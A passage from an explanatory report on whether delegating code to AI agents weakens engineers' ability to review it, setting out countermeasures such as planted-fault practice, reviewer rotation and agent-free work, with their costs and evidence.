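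- A company could randomly assign some engineers to do part of their work without agents for a year, then test everyone on planted faults. If both groups do equally well, delegation isn't making people worse reviewers.

Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise makes less difference to success over time, which would indicate that models are supplying the judgment that users now bring. Such a trend would be weaker evidence than this implies, because novices' success rates could also rise if they accept plausible work that an expert would have sent back, and session transcripts don't show what happens to the code later.

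### What a team can do

Each of these measures costs time, and few have had a direct test.

| Measure | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do some work without an agent | Slower work | Tested for learning a new library in one session; only recommended as regular practice |
| Have authors explain their changes aloud | About 15 minutes for two people per change | Recommended |
| Rotate reviewers | Slower reviews at first, and more missed faults if the newcomer reviews alone | Recommended |
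| Practice on planted faults | Preparation, plus perhaps an hour a month per person | Recommended as training; experiments have used planted faults only to measure people |
| Have junior staff ask for explanations and fix some errors themselves | A few minutes per small task, more on hard ones | Linked to higher quiz scores, but not tested by random assignment |

**Working without an agent** for half a day a week reduces someone's total output by only about 5% if the agent doubles their output the rest of the time. One engineer at Anthropic occasionally does this to stay sharp, even on problems that Claude could easily solve. The best tasks for it are in code the engineer will later have to review. Writing a small payments change by hand, for example, gives them practice and also teaches them the codebase, which a programming puzzle would not.

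**Explaining a change aloud** shows whether the author understands it, which the finished code may not show. Students who had used an agent could predict what a change would do to their game but often couldn't say what a piece of code was for, so a colleague should point to a line and ask why it is there. Asking "Why does the last payment get the extra cent?" would have exposed the faulty installment repair. For the company with 12 high-risk changes a day, explaining all of them would take six hours of staff time, so it makes little sense to do this for every change.

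**Rotating reviewers** means more than one person knows each part of the code. But payment and login code needs a reviewer who already knows it, so a newcomer should be a second reader until they can explain it themselves.

**Practice on planted faults** uses the same method as the audit but has a different purpose, so people should see the answers immediately and nobody should keep score. Oertel and colleagues used simple faults, such as a number that is off by one or a reversed condition, which take little time to prepare, while a realistic security hole takes an expert much longer. Some of the practice code should contain no faults, or people may learn to object to everything. In Oertel's experiment, 13% of the places participants marked as faulty in unfamiliar code had no fault.

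**Junior staff** need the most help because they don't have years of experience writing code by hand. They also take fewer questions to senior colleagues now, according to some of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic advises managers to make sure engineers keep learning as they work, and points to the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT. A team could also ask juniors to spend 20 minutes trying to fix an error before giving it to the agent. Pair programming may help too. In Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fung said that members of the Claude Code team learn a lot from watching each other work at pair-programming lunches. She considered the lunches a success, though this is only her impression.

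Companies may want to skip this training and hire experienced people instead. The Decoder's *Returns on intuition* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the company now hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition" have grown. That can work for one company, but if most do it, fewer people will get the early jobs where they would develop that intuition.

A team that already plants faults each month can test whether its training works by randomly choosing half its reviewers to start practicing three months before the rest, then comparing how many faults each half catches. As in the audit, only a large difference would be convincing, because each half would see only about 30 planted faults.
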